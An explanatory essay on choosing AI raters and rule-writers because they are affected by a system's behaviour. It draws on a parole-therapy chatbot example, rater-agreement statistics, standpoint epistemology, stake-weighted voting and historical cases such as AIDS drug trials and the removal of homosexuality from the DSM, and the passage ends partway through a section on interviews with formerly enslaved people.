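# Recruiting AI raters and evaluators because they are affected

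## What it means to choose raters because they are affected

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge how those systems behave. Some compare a model's answers, some try to provoke bad ones, and some help write the rules the model should follow. Developers often find them on crowdwork platforms, where anyone who passes a few checks can take a task. Some researchers and civic groups propose instead hiring people, or giving their answers extra weight, because they have experienced the issue in question or have a direct stake in the outcome. An *affected rater* is a person recruited on that basis.

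In an invented example, a man recently released from a California prison tells a chatbot that he is sleeping badly and has started drinking again, and asks whether to open up to the therapist his parole agent sent him to. The chatbot replies that therapy works best with full honesty, that whatever he says there stays confidential, and that he should call his parole agent if he is struggling. The facts that different raters would bring to this example are real.

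A crowdworker who knows nothing about parole will probably find the answer kind and sensible, but a lawyer will question the word "confidential". In *People v. Gonzales* (2013), the Supreme Court of California held that therapy ordered as a condition of parole can still be covered by the psychotherapist-patient privilege, the rule that lets patients keep such conversations private. The court also accepted that the therapist may report missed sessions, and that the state may require a parolee to waive the privilege, as California law already did for people who must register as sex offenders. In that case, a therapist had repeated the parolee's statements to a jury. The court ruled that this was an error but upheld the judgment against the parolee because the error had not changed the result. The lawyer would therefore mark the chatbot's answer as incomplete and ask for a caveat.

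Someone who has been on parole may object to nearly all of the chatbot's advice. *Community Models*, the Collective Intelligence Project's account of its work with groups that wrote rules for chatbots, describes one community of people returning from long prison terms. They worried that therapists employed by parole departments can relay conversations to parole agents, so that standard advice often puts former prisoners at risk. The chatbot recommends calling the parole agent, who is responsible for surveillance as well as services under the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Operations Manual*. The man cannot simply stay away either, because the California Code of Regulations counts an unexcused absence from a required parole clinic as a violation.

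The former parolee was objecting to a risk, and CIP doesn't report how often therapists pass things on. Still, outsiders have trouble looking up this kind of knowledge. *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (Savage, Nava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 men who had been through California's parole process. The men said official guidance was largely absent. They had learned how hearings work from other prisoners, some of whom questioned each man after his hearing and compiled profiles of individual commissioners.

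### Where human judgment enters a model

The crowdworker, the lawyer and the former parolee could each influence the chatbot at three points.

The best known is preference training, which trains a model on people's choices between answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, people rank several possible answers to a prompt. If more than one person ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a second system that can score any answer, including answers no human has seen. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If most raters reward warm reassurance about therapy, the reward model will probably give higher scores to warm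 reassurance in conversations none of them read.

Red-teaming means probing a system for harmful or faulty behaviour. Red-teamers have to judge where to look and whether a response is a failure. Few crowdworkers would think to ask a chatbot about a therapist paid by the parole department, and fewer would recognise the reply above as a bad one.

The third point is the constitution, a written list of principles used to train or steer a model. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the original procedure. The developer has a model revise its own draft answers using one principle after another, and trains on the results. A model also compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ratings. People then exercise their judgment mainly in drafting the list. According to Lawfare,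 an outlet for legal and security analysis, employees of the AI companies write most of these documents, with some outside consultation. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* contrasts Anthropic's earlier, shorter set of principles with its 2026 constitution, which explains at length why its model Claude should behave in certain ways.

The three points differ in how widely a single contribution applies. One sentence in a constitution, such as an instruction to suggest a lawyer before a parole officer, can affect every conversation about parole, whereas a rating is one comparison among a very large number. It therefore matters more who writes that sentence than who gives any one rating.

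### Three grounds for choosing raters

A developer can choose raters because they are representative of a population, because they are experts, or because they are affected. For the parole answer, these grounds select different people. If one adult in 300 were on parole, a representative panel of 300 adults would include one parolee. An expert panel would consist of parole lawyers and clinical psychologists. A panel of affected people would consist of people who have been on parole, and perhaps their families. Someone can qualify on two grounds, as does the co-author of the parole survey who spent over 25 years in prison, but overlap between the panels isn't guaranteed.

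Recent projects give examples of each. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for turning public input into a constitution; CIP, which ran the project with Anthropic, drew participants from a representative sample of the US public. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations about adolescent mental health, relied on twelve clinicians. Seven were recruited through an open posting that drew more than 100 applications. Applicants needed a clinical licence and direct experience of treating adolescents, so a teenager who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis could not have qualified. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, gives each model response to three bilingual raters with lived experience of the place concerned. Lived experience was not the only ground for selection, since raters also needed relevant work experience, and for Korean the project's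 own research partners did the rating. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), another mental-health project, combined two grounds, with 14 clinicians and 6 patients in its focus groups.

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes affected people from experts. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) points to a recital that separately lists representatives of affected groups and independent experts among those whom deployers of a system "could involve". The recital doesn't specify how to identify the groups or who may speak for them.

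A developer also needs to know what the raters are for, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about something the designers don't know, or hold some authority to decide. OpenAI's researchers used raters in the first role for InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such a test could exclude a former parolee because he thought the designers were wrong about therapy, even though that disagreement was what made him worth hiring.

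Affected raters are easiest to justify as a source of evidence, because people in a situation may foresee harms that outsiders miss. Coyne argues that a panel used for this purpose needs a wide range of experiences more than it needs correct proportions. It is harder to show that affected raters have authority, because in his account raters acquire it partly by being a random or representative selection of the public. A panel made up only of affected people is neither, so anyone who claims authority for it needs a different argument.

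"Affected" can mean having lived experience or having a stake, and people often have one without the other. *Lived experience* is first-hand experience of a condition, event or form of treatment, as opposed to knowledge from study or observation. A *stake* is how much a person stands to gain or lose from how the system behaves. For example, a man who finished parole ten years ago has lived experience of it but may no longer have a stake, while a prisoner who will be released next month has a large stake but has never been on parole. The men whom Savage and colleagues surveyed had already had their hearings, and many of the tools they imagined would serve people still in prison.

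Questionnaires for raters tend to cover their experience. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic language, records whether its raters had been targets of such language or had only seen it. Of the 16 who answered, 5 had been targets, 2 of them extensively. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) offered raters four descriptions of their link to a topic, none of which measures what they stand to lose: direct personal experience, close membership of the community, professional or academic knowledge, or an observer's interest.

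*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes choosing which stakeholders take part by harm, urgency, legitimacy and power. Harm means how badly a project could damage a person's interests, and the paper's example is cancer patients subject to a diagnostic algorithm. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) notes that a system can also affect people who never use it, and asks whether everyone is a stakeholder in a public-facing system. If everyone is, a panel of affected people is no different from a representative panel. Choosing raters by stake therefore requires a threshold for how much a person has at risk, or at least a ranking of people by that risk.

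### Recruiting people and counting their answers

A developer who invites affected people onto a panel still has to decide how much their answers count. Suppose six crowdworkers prefer the reassuring parole answer and three former parolees prefer a more guarded one. With one vote each, the reassuring answer wins by six to three, and recruiting the former parolees has had no effect on the outcome. If each former parolee's vote counts three times, the guarded answer wins by nine to six. The developer could also change the result by keeping the votes equal and recruiting more former parolees.

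Coyne and Conitzer et al. both treat the choice of raters and the method of combining their answers as separate decisions. Coyne adds that if a developer chooses raters for the different harms they might recognise, averaging away their differences defeats the purpose. Conversely, giving extra weight to former parolees' answers has no effect if the panel includes no former parolees.

### Why the question arises for normative judgments

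For many labelling tasks, it matters little whether the raters are affected. If four out of five people say that a photograph shows a bicycle, the fifth was probably not paying attention, and a majority vote removes the error. Part of the parole answer also has a correct label, because whether a therapist may report a missed session is a question of law that the lawyer can look up. But there is no correct answer to look up when deciding whether a chatbot should encourage a frightened man to confide in that therapist, given what he might gain or lose. Munir and colleagues make the same point about hate speech, which has no correct label independent of the people labelling it.

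Recruiting experts does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers with a shared rubric. Their agreement was poor on every measure and worst for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another focused on keeping the patient engaged, and the third gave more room to culture. Three psychiatrists are a small sample, but they are enough to show that shared professional training does not guarantee a shared standard. General raters pose a different problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many responses in such tasks express no real preference, which is plausibly the case when a crowdworker who has never thought about parole rates answers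 about it.

When there is no answer key, a majority vote decides whose view prevails, and small groups rarely form a majority. Suppose each text is judged by five raters drawn at random from a large pool, and one in ten people in the pool belongs to the group that the text targets. About 59% of the panels will have no member of that group, and fewer than 1% will have a majority from it. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) raise this problem for hate speech, using a dataset with five raters per text. They hold that members of the targeted group are typically well placed to judge a text, both because they know the harm best (the *knowledge reason*) and because it falls on them (the *entitlement reason*). Whether their ratings differ from other people's is an empirical question.

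The idea of choosing raters because they are affected comes partly from participatory design, in which the people who will live with a system help to design it. Participatory design had a literature by the early 1990s, and researchers later applied it to making language datasets. One pressing reason to do so came from content moderation. In *Advancing Data Equity*, Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025) note that Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic comments, gave disproportionately high toxicity scores to tweets with features of African American English. In the DataWorks project, by contrast, a community initiative labelled data in that dialect. Fleisig and colleagues cite a similar case, in which people familiar with a community's language made better-informed judgments about gang-related tweets than annotators without that background. Health research contributed the practice of asking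 patients to advise on studies as well as take part in them. Disability activists contributed the slogan "nothing about us without us", which Savage and colleagues apply to people who have been in prison.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Many of the studies in this field report how far raters agree, and a common measure is *Krippendorff's alpha*. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

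α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

If two raters each mark five answers as harmful or fine, and they agree that two are harmful and two are fine but split on the fifth, observed disagreement is 1/5, or 0.2. Chance disagreement is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all ten differ. Five marks are "harmful" and five are "fine", so whichever mark is drawn first, five of the remaining nine differ from it, and chance disagreement is 5/9, or about 0.56. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.56, or about 0.64. If the raters had split on three answers, with the same totals of "harmful" and "fine" marks, alpha would have been −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

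Alpha's correction for chance matters most when harm is rare. If two raters both call nine out of ten answers fine and disagree on the tenth, they agree 90% of the time, but alpha is exactly 0. Their ratings give no evidence that they can agree on which answers are harmful. For graded scales, a version of alpha treats a one-step gap as a smaller disagreement than a four-step gap.

A low alpha can have more than one cause. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of −0.203 on one of the qualities that the three psychiatrists rated, which they attribute to systematic differences between the psychiatrists and not to carelessness. Munir and colleagues obtained 0.111 from one group of raters and 0.066 from another that had first discussed their own experiences with a chatbot. Both figures are close to chance, but the researchers had deliberately picked posts that people of different backgrounds would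 read differently, and they warn against using the figures to judge the raters. Coyne's general rule is that agreement is a sensible test when raters are all aiming at one standard, but a poor one when they are there to show the range of opinion in a population.

Alpha also doesn't show who disagreed with whom. If the panel of six crowdworkers and three former parolees split six to three on every answer, alpha would be the same whether the three dissenters were always the former parolees or a different three each time. Only a separate alpha for each group would show the difference.

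## Deciding why affected people should count for more

The people who bear a harm usually know it best, so a developer can hire affected raters without deciding whether they should count for more because of what they know or because they are entitled to a say. The choice matters when only one of these reasons applies. A lawyer who has represented two hundred parolees knows a great deal about parole but will never live under it. A prisoner due for release next month will soon live under it but knows little about it.

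### The knowledge reason as an argument

The knowledge reason has four premises:

1. Affected people know facts about a harm that other people miss.
2. They notice harms sooner.
3. They judge better what ought to be done.
4. A developer who wants good judgments should give more weight to people who judge better.

Few people would dispute that better judges deserve more weight. The claims about facts, noticing and judgment are all disputed, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

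Most of the support for giving affected people more weight comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Sandra Harding and other theorists took the Marxist idea that workers see capitalist society from a revealing position and extended it to women and other groups without privilege. They hold that such positions are productive starting points for enquiry, which is a modest claim because a good starting point need not lead to the right answers. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) states the central idea as the "inversion thesis" that people whom society pushes to the margins may know different things from the privileged, or know some things better.

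Being affected may give a person better insight but does not guarantee it. Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, report two standard criticisms of the theory, that it assumes all members of an oppressed group are alike and that it automatically credits them with superior insight. Both criticisms could be made of a scheme that gives every former prisoner extra weight, whatever he has seen or thought about.

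### Knowing, noticing and judging

The claim about facts is the easiest to support. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, recalls a prisoner who mentioned that in several years in prison nobody had offered him a boiled egg. An outsider listing what prisoners go without probably wouldn't think of eggs, but once the prisoner has mentioned them, anyone can check the menus.

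Lidal Dror's *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* (2023) uses this availability as an objection. According to Vanello's *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025), Dror imagines Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement. Jane knows every descriptive and moral fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States, but she has never suffered it and doesn't know how it feels. Dror still finds it implausible that she understands the workings of racism less well than people who have suffered it, because what makes oppression wrong is largely how people are treated, and an observer can establish that. Dror concludes that oppressed people tend to know more, since they have more relevant experience and more motive to learn, but that outsiders could in principle catch up.

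Developers can rarely hire someone like Jane. A tendency to know more justifies recruiting former parolees over randomly chosen crowdworkers, but not over parole lawyers. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a short essay that responds to Dror, adds that social position can serve as a proxy for sources of knowledge that nobody can observe directly. On that view, a developer who can't measure what applicants know about parole may use time on parole as a rough indicator, but should drop it once a direct test is available.

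Dror allows an exception for claims that are true or false because of how people feel, such as the claim that a remark is hurtful. On these claims, the people concerned have an advantage that no amount of study can match. The exception matters a good deal for rating work, because raters often have to judge whether a message is insulting or distressing. Jane could predict how the people concerned would feel, but their feelings determine the right answer.

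Vanello finds this exception too limited, because on one reading it treats people as smoke alarms, which register a harm without understanding it. Vanello argues that someone who has been wronged must also fit the event into her life story, and that the pain of doing so is part of what makes the act wrong. A person who has reflected on that pain can explain this part of the wrong to others. One of Vanello's examples is Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University whom a senior scientist repeatedly molested. She developed chronic pain, asked for a transfer, and resigned when she did not get one. When a claims investigator asked why she had left, she said her reasons were personal, and her claim for unemployment benefits failed.

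Wood knew better than anyone what had happened to her, but the investigator learned almost nothing from her answer on the form, because she was ashamed and did not yet have the concept of sexual harassment. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it hermeneutical injustice when people suffer a wrong that their society has given them no words for. Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, traces the advantage of marginalised people both to what they experience and to the resources they have for understanding it. According to Briana Toole, whose account Vanello summarises, people acquire those resources by meeting others with similar experiences and working out together what was wrong. Toole adds that outsiders can join in and learn the same things. A developer who sends a rating form to isolated individuals gets their experience, but may not get the understanding that such groups build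 up.

Toole also explains why affected people might notice harms sooner. They pay attention to things that others have no reason to notice, they get into the habit of looking, and they have a motive to see clearly. A parolee asks who employs the therapist because his freedom could depend on the answer. The advantage should be smaller for harms that are easy to see. Vanello grants that a bus passenger who has never been sexually harassed can recognise harassment at once when she sees a man rubbing himself against a woman.

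Disadvantage can also keep people from finding things out. In an interview in Persuasion, a magazine, Yascha Mounk points out that oppressed people are often excluded from groups they could learn from. The philosopher Rachel Fraser replies that scholars in the debate are acutely aware of how disadvantage harms people as knowers. A parolee may discover that his agent knows what he told his therapist, but he would need the developer's logs to learn that the chatbot had given a thousand other men the same advice.

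A developer could test whether affected people notice faults first by giving affected and unaffected people the same system and recording who first reports each problem that both groups later accept as a fault. The philosophers argue mainly from cases, which can show that affected people sometimes notice first, but not how often.

It is harder to show that affected people are better judges of what ought to be done. Laurence Thomas's *Moral deference* (1993) is an early defence of giving their accounts special standing. Thomas argued that even a good person cannot work out by reason and imagination alone what a wrong means to someone from a group that society holds in low regard. He concluded that listeners owe that person a presumption in favour of their account, although it may still be mistaken.

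In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams turn the presumption into a duty that other considerations can override. They give the example of a non-binary person who tells a restaurant owner that using mermaids and aliens on the sign for the all-gender toilet is harmful. They argue that the owner ought to believe this and take the sign down. They also treat the duty to believe separately from the duty to act, so an owner who remains unconvinced may still have to remove the sign. A developer could likewise change the parole answer on the former prisoners' word without being sure they are right.

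Their defence of deference rests partly on the claim that marginalised people have more of the relevant non-moral information. The developer could also test this by telling the crowdworkers what the former parolees know about therapists and parole agents, then asking both groups to rate the answer again. If the crowdworkers then agree with the former parolees, the former parolees' advantage lay in their information, and a briefing sheet could pass much of it on. If the groups still disagree, they are weighing the same facts differently, and the test can't show which group weighs them better. For example, a man whose therapist once betrayed him may overrate that danger and think too little about the men whom therapy kept sober.

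Philosophers also disagree about how far deference should go. Sodoma argues that listeners should try to understand testimony about oppression through empathy, but should not make understanding it a condition of accepting it. OpenAI came close to imposing that condition when it turned away raters who disagreed too often with its researchers. Tilton and Toole, by contrast, warn that people from dominant groups who habitually defer never develop the relevant understanding themselves. A developer can guard against this by asking affected raters for their reasons as well as their scores.

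### Adaptive preferences

The main objection to the knowledge reason is that people can get used to bad treatment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for what happens when people unintentionally stop wanting what they cannot have.

Amartya Sen applied the point to deprivation, using a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows, although widows were especially deprived. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who lacked clean water and enough food. They did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation.

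Something similar could happen with raters. A man who has spent twenty years in prison may assume that staff repeat whatever he tells them, and so see nothing wrong with a chatbot that refers him to them. The objection is awkward for standpoint theory because it implies that the same disadvantage produces both the special knowledge and the damaged judgment. In *Epistemic Oppression and Epistemic Privilege*, Fricker herself argues that powerful people have an unfair advantage in shaping how everyone understands society. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a related worry about training AI on preferences. Oppressive norms can make people want things that go against their interests, and we can't tell from the preferences alone when this has happened.

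The objection weakens some parts of the knowledge reason more than others. A widow who calls her health good can still report accurately how often she eats. Adaptation mainly distorts her sense of what is normal and what she could reasonably demand, which in turn distorts her judgment of what ought to be done. It can also keep her from recognizing that something is a harm. A developer who suspects adaptation therefore has reason to ask people what happened as well as whether it was acceptable.

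Standpoint theorists can reply that they never expected experience alone to produce insight. Toole's groups do roughly what the programme in Andhra Pradesh did, and Nussbaum reports that the women demanded clean water and electricity after that programme. A developer could recruit from groups that have already had such discussions, but their members may no longer be typical of affected people, and some of what they say may come from whoever led the discussion.

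People who have grown used to bad treatment usually report too little of it. Former prisoners' objections to an answer are therefore stronger evidence that something is wrong with it, and their approval is weaker evidence that it is safe. This supports treating affected raters' complaints as warnings, provided they have no strategic reason to complain, but not their silence as evidence of safety.

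Finally, apparent acceptance does not always result from adaptation. Farzulla (2026) notes in *The Axiom of Consent* that somebody who picks the less harmful of two imposed options has not thereby agreed to the exclusion of all the others. Similarly, a rater who must choose between two answers may know that both are bad, so her choice doesn't show that she finds the winner acceptable. A developer who suspects adaptation should first check whether the task let her say that both answers were bad. Otherwise the developer could dismiss any affected rater whose approval seemed inconvenient.

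### A say in proportion to what is at stake

The entitlement reason doesn't depend on any of these claims about knowledge. It comes from the *all-affected principle* in democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, which in turn depends partly on who takes part. To avoid this circle, he argued, the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world.

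Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This makes such a broad membership workable, because nearly everyone may have a say in how chatbots discuss parole but most people's share will be tiny. The proposal also protects small groups with a lot at stake from being outvoted by larger groups with less at stake.

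Farzulla's preprint gives the idea a formula. It starts from the principle that nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, with each person's standing weighted by stake. A decision then counts as authorised if

(total stake of those who consent ÷ total stake of everyone affected) ≥ θ

where θ (theta) is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose three parolees each have a stake of 10 in a proposed rule for the chatbot, and twenty other users each have a stake of 1. The twenty consent and the parolees refuse. Although 87% of the people agree, they hold only 20 of the 50 units of stake, or 40%, so the rule fails if θ is one half. At θ = 1, which is the principle in its strict form, any affected person can veto the rule, and it no longer matters how large anyone's stake is. Farzulla treats lower thresholds as practical relaxations that do not satisfy the principle itself.

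The calculation requires measuring stakes on a common scale, and Farzulla concedes that there may not be one. A parolee might lose his freedom, while another user might get slightly worse advice about sleep. Measuring both losses in money would leave out dignity and rights. Farzulla suggests that when stakes can't be compared, reporting each class of affected people separately may be more honest than combining them into a single number.

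Stakes may also be uncertain. If each parolee's stake in the example is 5 instead of 10, the other users hold 20 of 35 units, or 57%, and the rule passes. Farzulla advises repeating the calculation for every plausible set of stakes and, if the verdict changes, reporting that it depends on how stakes are measured, which is unsettled. People may also exaggerate their stakes if larger stakes give them more power.

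A developer also can't measure stakes by counting complaints. Farzulla would identify affected people by their exposure to the decision's consequences, because people whose harm is delayed or suppressed still have a stake when they are silent. The Calcutta widows would count under this rule even though they reported good health.

Someone still has to decide how much weight each group gets. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, define stakeholders as everyone affected, often including the public at large. They accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight at some stages of development than at others. They want these weights to be set democratically too, for instance by a council with expert advisers. The developer would then not decide alone, but someone would have to choose the council's members, which again raises the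 question of how much each group should count.

Even a large vote may give a person little power. Farzulla distinguishes a formal vote from effective influence, which also depends on who sets the agenda and the options. A parolee who rates two answers had no part in writing either one or in deciding whether the chatbot should discuss parole. If he is entitled to a say in proportion to his stake, letting him rate more answers may not provide it, and helping to draft the rules would come closer.

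### One proposal, two justifications

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that if most raters are insensitive to a form of discrimination, a system trained on their combined judgments will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy they consider is to choose the people most directly affected by the potential harms as annotators. They say a developer could justify this on normative grounds or because those people tend to be better informed. For the second reason they cite Dror, whose paper supports it only as a tendency.

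Their other examples depend on the knowledge reason to different degrees. They consider giving copyright holders a veto over a model that copies their work, even if most users would enjoy its stories. The veto makes sense out of respect for the owners' claims, whether or not owners judge stories better than readers do. They also mention placing all the weight on whoever dislikes an outcome most. Strong dislike could mean that someone knows about a harm or has a large stake in avoiding it, and the rule doesn't distinguish the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe elicited preferences in general as information about what people really care about. That description fits the knowledge reason better than the entitlement reason, under which a vote should count even when the developer learns nothing new from it.

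### What each reason implies for a scheme

A developer who relies on the knowledge reason is predicting that affected people know more, and evidence can prove that wrong. Records or later events can settle some of what raters say about parole, such as whether a particular clinic passes on what its patients say. The developer has reason to give former parolees extra weight on such questions only if they answer them better than other people do. A parole lawyer, a retired parole agent or a sister who has helped three brothers through the system may also do better, and the scheme should admit them too. Accuracy scores are unavailable for questions about what the chatbot ought to say, so the evidence there is weaker, but the briefing test can still show how much of a disagreement comes from missing facts.

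Accuracy data can't refute the entitlement reason. The prisoner who will be released next month keeps his place on the panel even if the lawyer predicts the effects of parole rules better, much as citizens keep their votes when experts know more about the economy. The lawyer can advise the panel but has no claim to a seat, and neither does the man who finished parole ten years ago, unless the outcome still affects him. Evidence could still count against such a scheme by showing that its members had little at stake, that their answers changed nothing, or that it left out people with just as much to lose.

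The two reasons also lead to different responses when a rater has adapted to mistreatment and come to accept it. If affected people count for more because of what they know, she is a less reliable source, and the developer may rely on her less. If they count for more because they are entitled to a say, she is still owed hers, and the developer has a duty to make sure that she has real options and knows about them.

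If trained crowdworkers or a model learned to predict former parolees' ratings perfectly, a developer who had hired the parolees only for what they knew could stop hiring them. A developer who had hired people on parole because the decision was partly theirs would still need to hire them, since predicting people's ratings does not give them a say in the decision.

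## Checking the case against history

According to the knowledge reason, affected people judge some matters better than others do, and past disputes offer a rough test of this. The informative disputes are those in which affected people contradicted experts or a majority and later evidence showed who was right. In three well-known cases, that evidence supported the affected people. AIDS activists criticised drug trials, gay activists denied that homosexuality was an illness, and formerly enslaved people contradicted claims that slavery had been benign. In three other cases, the testimony proved unreliable. Parents blamed a vaccine for autism, therapy patients reported abuse they had only just remembered, and disabled people appeared to type messages while a helper held their hand.

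### AIDS activists and drug trials

In the 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required proof from trials before it approved a drug, and people with AIDS often died before the proof arrived. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) and Epstein's later book *Impure Science* follow the activists who challenged this system. They first demanded early access to experimental drugs, arguing that patients had a right to take the risk. By the late 1980s they were also attacking how researchers designed trials.

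Most clinical researchers wanted uniform participants, so that only the drug could explain a difference in results. They turned away people with unusual test values or a history of other medicines, and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took other drugs without permission. The activists said these rules were spoiling the data. Patients lied to get into trials and broke the rules once enrolled, while other trials offered so little that hardly anyone joined. Terry Sutton, who had an eye infection that threatened his sight, could not enter one trial because he had already taken another drug for it. He said his roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. Researchers would not have learned this from their enrolment forms, and patients had good reason to hide it.

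The activists backed their testimony with technical knowledge. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter with no scientific training, listed every word he needed to learn, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. The activists also took up an existing argument among researchers. Alvan Feinstein, an authority on trials at Yale, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" trials, which accept the messiness of ordinary medical practice. With allies among statisticians and ethicists, the activists won broader entry rules, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines during trials. They also gained voting seats on the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. Researchers evidently came to accept much of the criticism, but their acceptance is weaker evidence than a measured improvement in the trials would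 be.

The demand for early access has a more mixed record. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, a change that POZ's *Protease Inhibited* attributes to pressure from AIDS activists. A company could sell a drug after showing that it improved a marker such as the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In return, the company promised to find out later whether the drug kept people alive or in better health.

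Harrington (1996), in *Access versus Answers*, discusses ddC, a drug that thousands of patients were already taking in underground copies. The FDA approved it for use alongside AZT, the standard drug, on what Harrington considers flimsy evidence. The manufacturer never ran the follow-up studies it had promised. In 1993 a trial failed to show that the combination worked better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT.

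Some activists then changed sides. "We were naive," says Spencer Cox of the Treatment Action Group, to which Harrington also belonged, in Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. In June 1994 the group and its allies asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first drug to reach that stage from a new class called protease inhibitors. They proposed a trial of 18,000 people, half of whom would receive a placebo on top of standard care. Other activists accused them of trying to destroy accelerated approval.

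The group also designed a trial of ritonavir, another protease inhibitor, that randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo but let them all take whichever older drugs they liked. In February 1996 the manufacturer announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Harrington, who was a party to the dispute, calls the campaign a qualified success. His opponents could reply that saquinavir, the drug his group had wanted to hold back, also prolonged lives when combined with an older drug, as Harrington himself reports. People still disagree about the shortcut. In UChicago News' *Are Your Medications Safe and Effective?*, the Harvard physician Jerry Avorn says it has let more than half of all new drugs onto the market before their makers had proved that they help.

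It was never clear how many patients the activists spoke for. One of them told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Harrington similarly describes his rivals as a vocal minority with excellent access to health care. Most people with HIV lacked that access, and many did not want toxic, expensive drugs without clear evidence of benefit.

### The diagnosis of homosexuality

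The American Psychiatric Association (APA) classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition of its diagnostic manual in 1952, and as a "sexual deviation" in the second in 1968. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces how this changed. Gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the association then gave them a place on the programme. Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings told psychiatrists about the stigma the diagnosis caused. In 1972 John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who disguised himself for fear of losing his career, described discrimination within the profession. The activists claimed that homosexuality was not an illness and that calling it one did harm.

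Evidence for the first claim already existed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions mainly from people who sought treatment, and other theorists had studied prisoners. Gay people knew many gay men who were neither patients nor prisoners, so they had a better sample on this point.

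The APA also had to decide what a mental disorder is. Robert Spitzer, who led its review, concluded that nearly all the other disorders in the manual regularly caused distress or impaired a person's ability to function, and that homosexuality did not. Under that definition, gay people's testimony became direct evidence, because people are well placed to say whether they are distressed. The APA's trustees removed the diagnosis in December 1973. Opponents forced a referendum, in which 58% of the 10,000 members who voted upheld the decision.

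*The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* traces the change to the protests and the debate they started, rather than to any single discovery. Most psychiatrists had ignored Hooker's results for more than a decade. The activists may therefore have contributed mainly by making the profession look at evidence it already had.

Gay people had not always agreed on whether homosexuality was an illness. Drescher notes that some mid-century gay organisations accepted the illness model, preferring it to being condemned as sinners, and worked with professionals who offered cures. If the APA had consulted only those organisations in 1955, the affected people it heard from would have confirmed the diagnosis.

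### Interviews with formerly enslaved people

Ulrich B. Phillips, the leading American historian of slavery in the early twentieth century, presented the plantation as a kindly institution and distrusted what former slaves said about it. Two bodies of testimony contradicted him. People who had escaped from slavery published accounts of their lives before and during the Civil War, and between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a government employment scheme, interviewed elderly people who had been born into slavery.

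Historians sometimes found documents that confirmed the published accounts. In *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* (1861), Harriet Jacobs described how her owner had pursued her sexually and she had hidden for almost seven years in a tiny attic space. Many scholars thought the book was a novel by its white editor. In 1981 Jean Fagan Yellin used Jacobs's letters to show that Jacobs had written it herself, and later matched people and events in the book to historical records.

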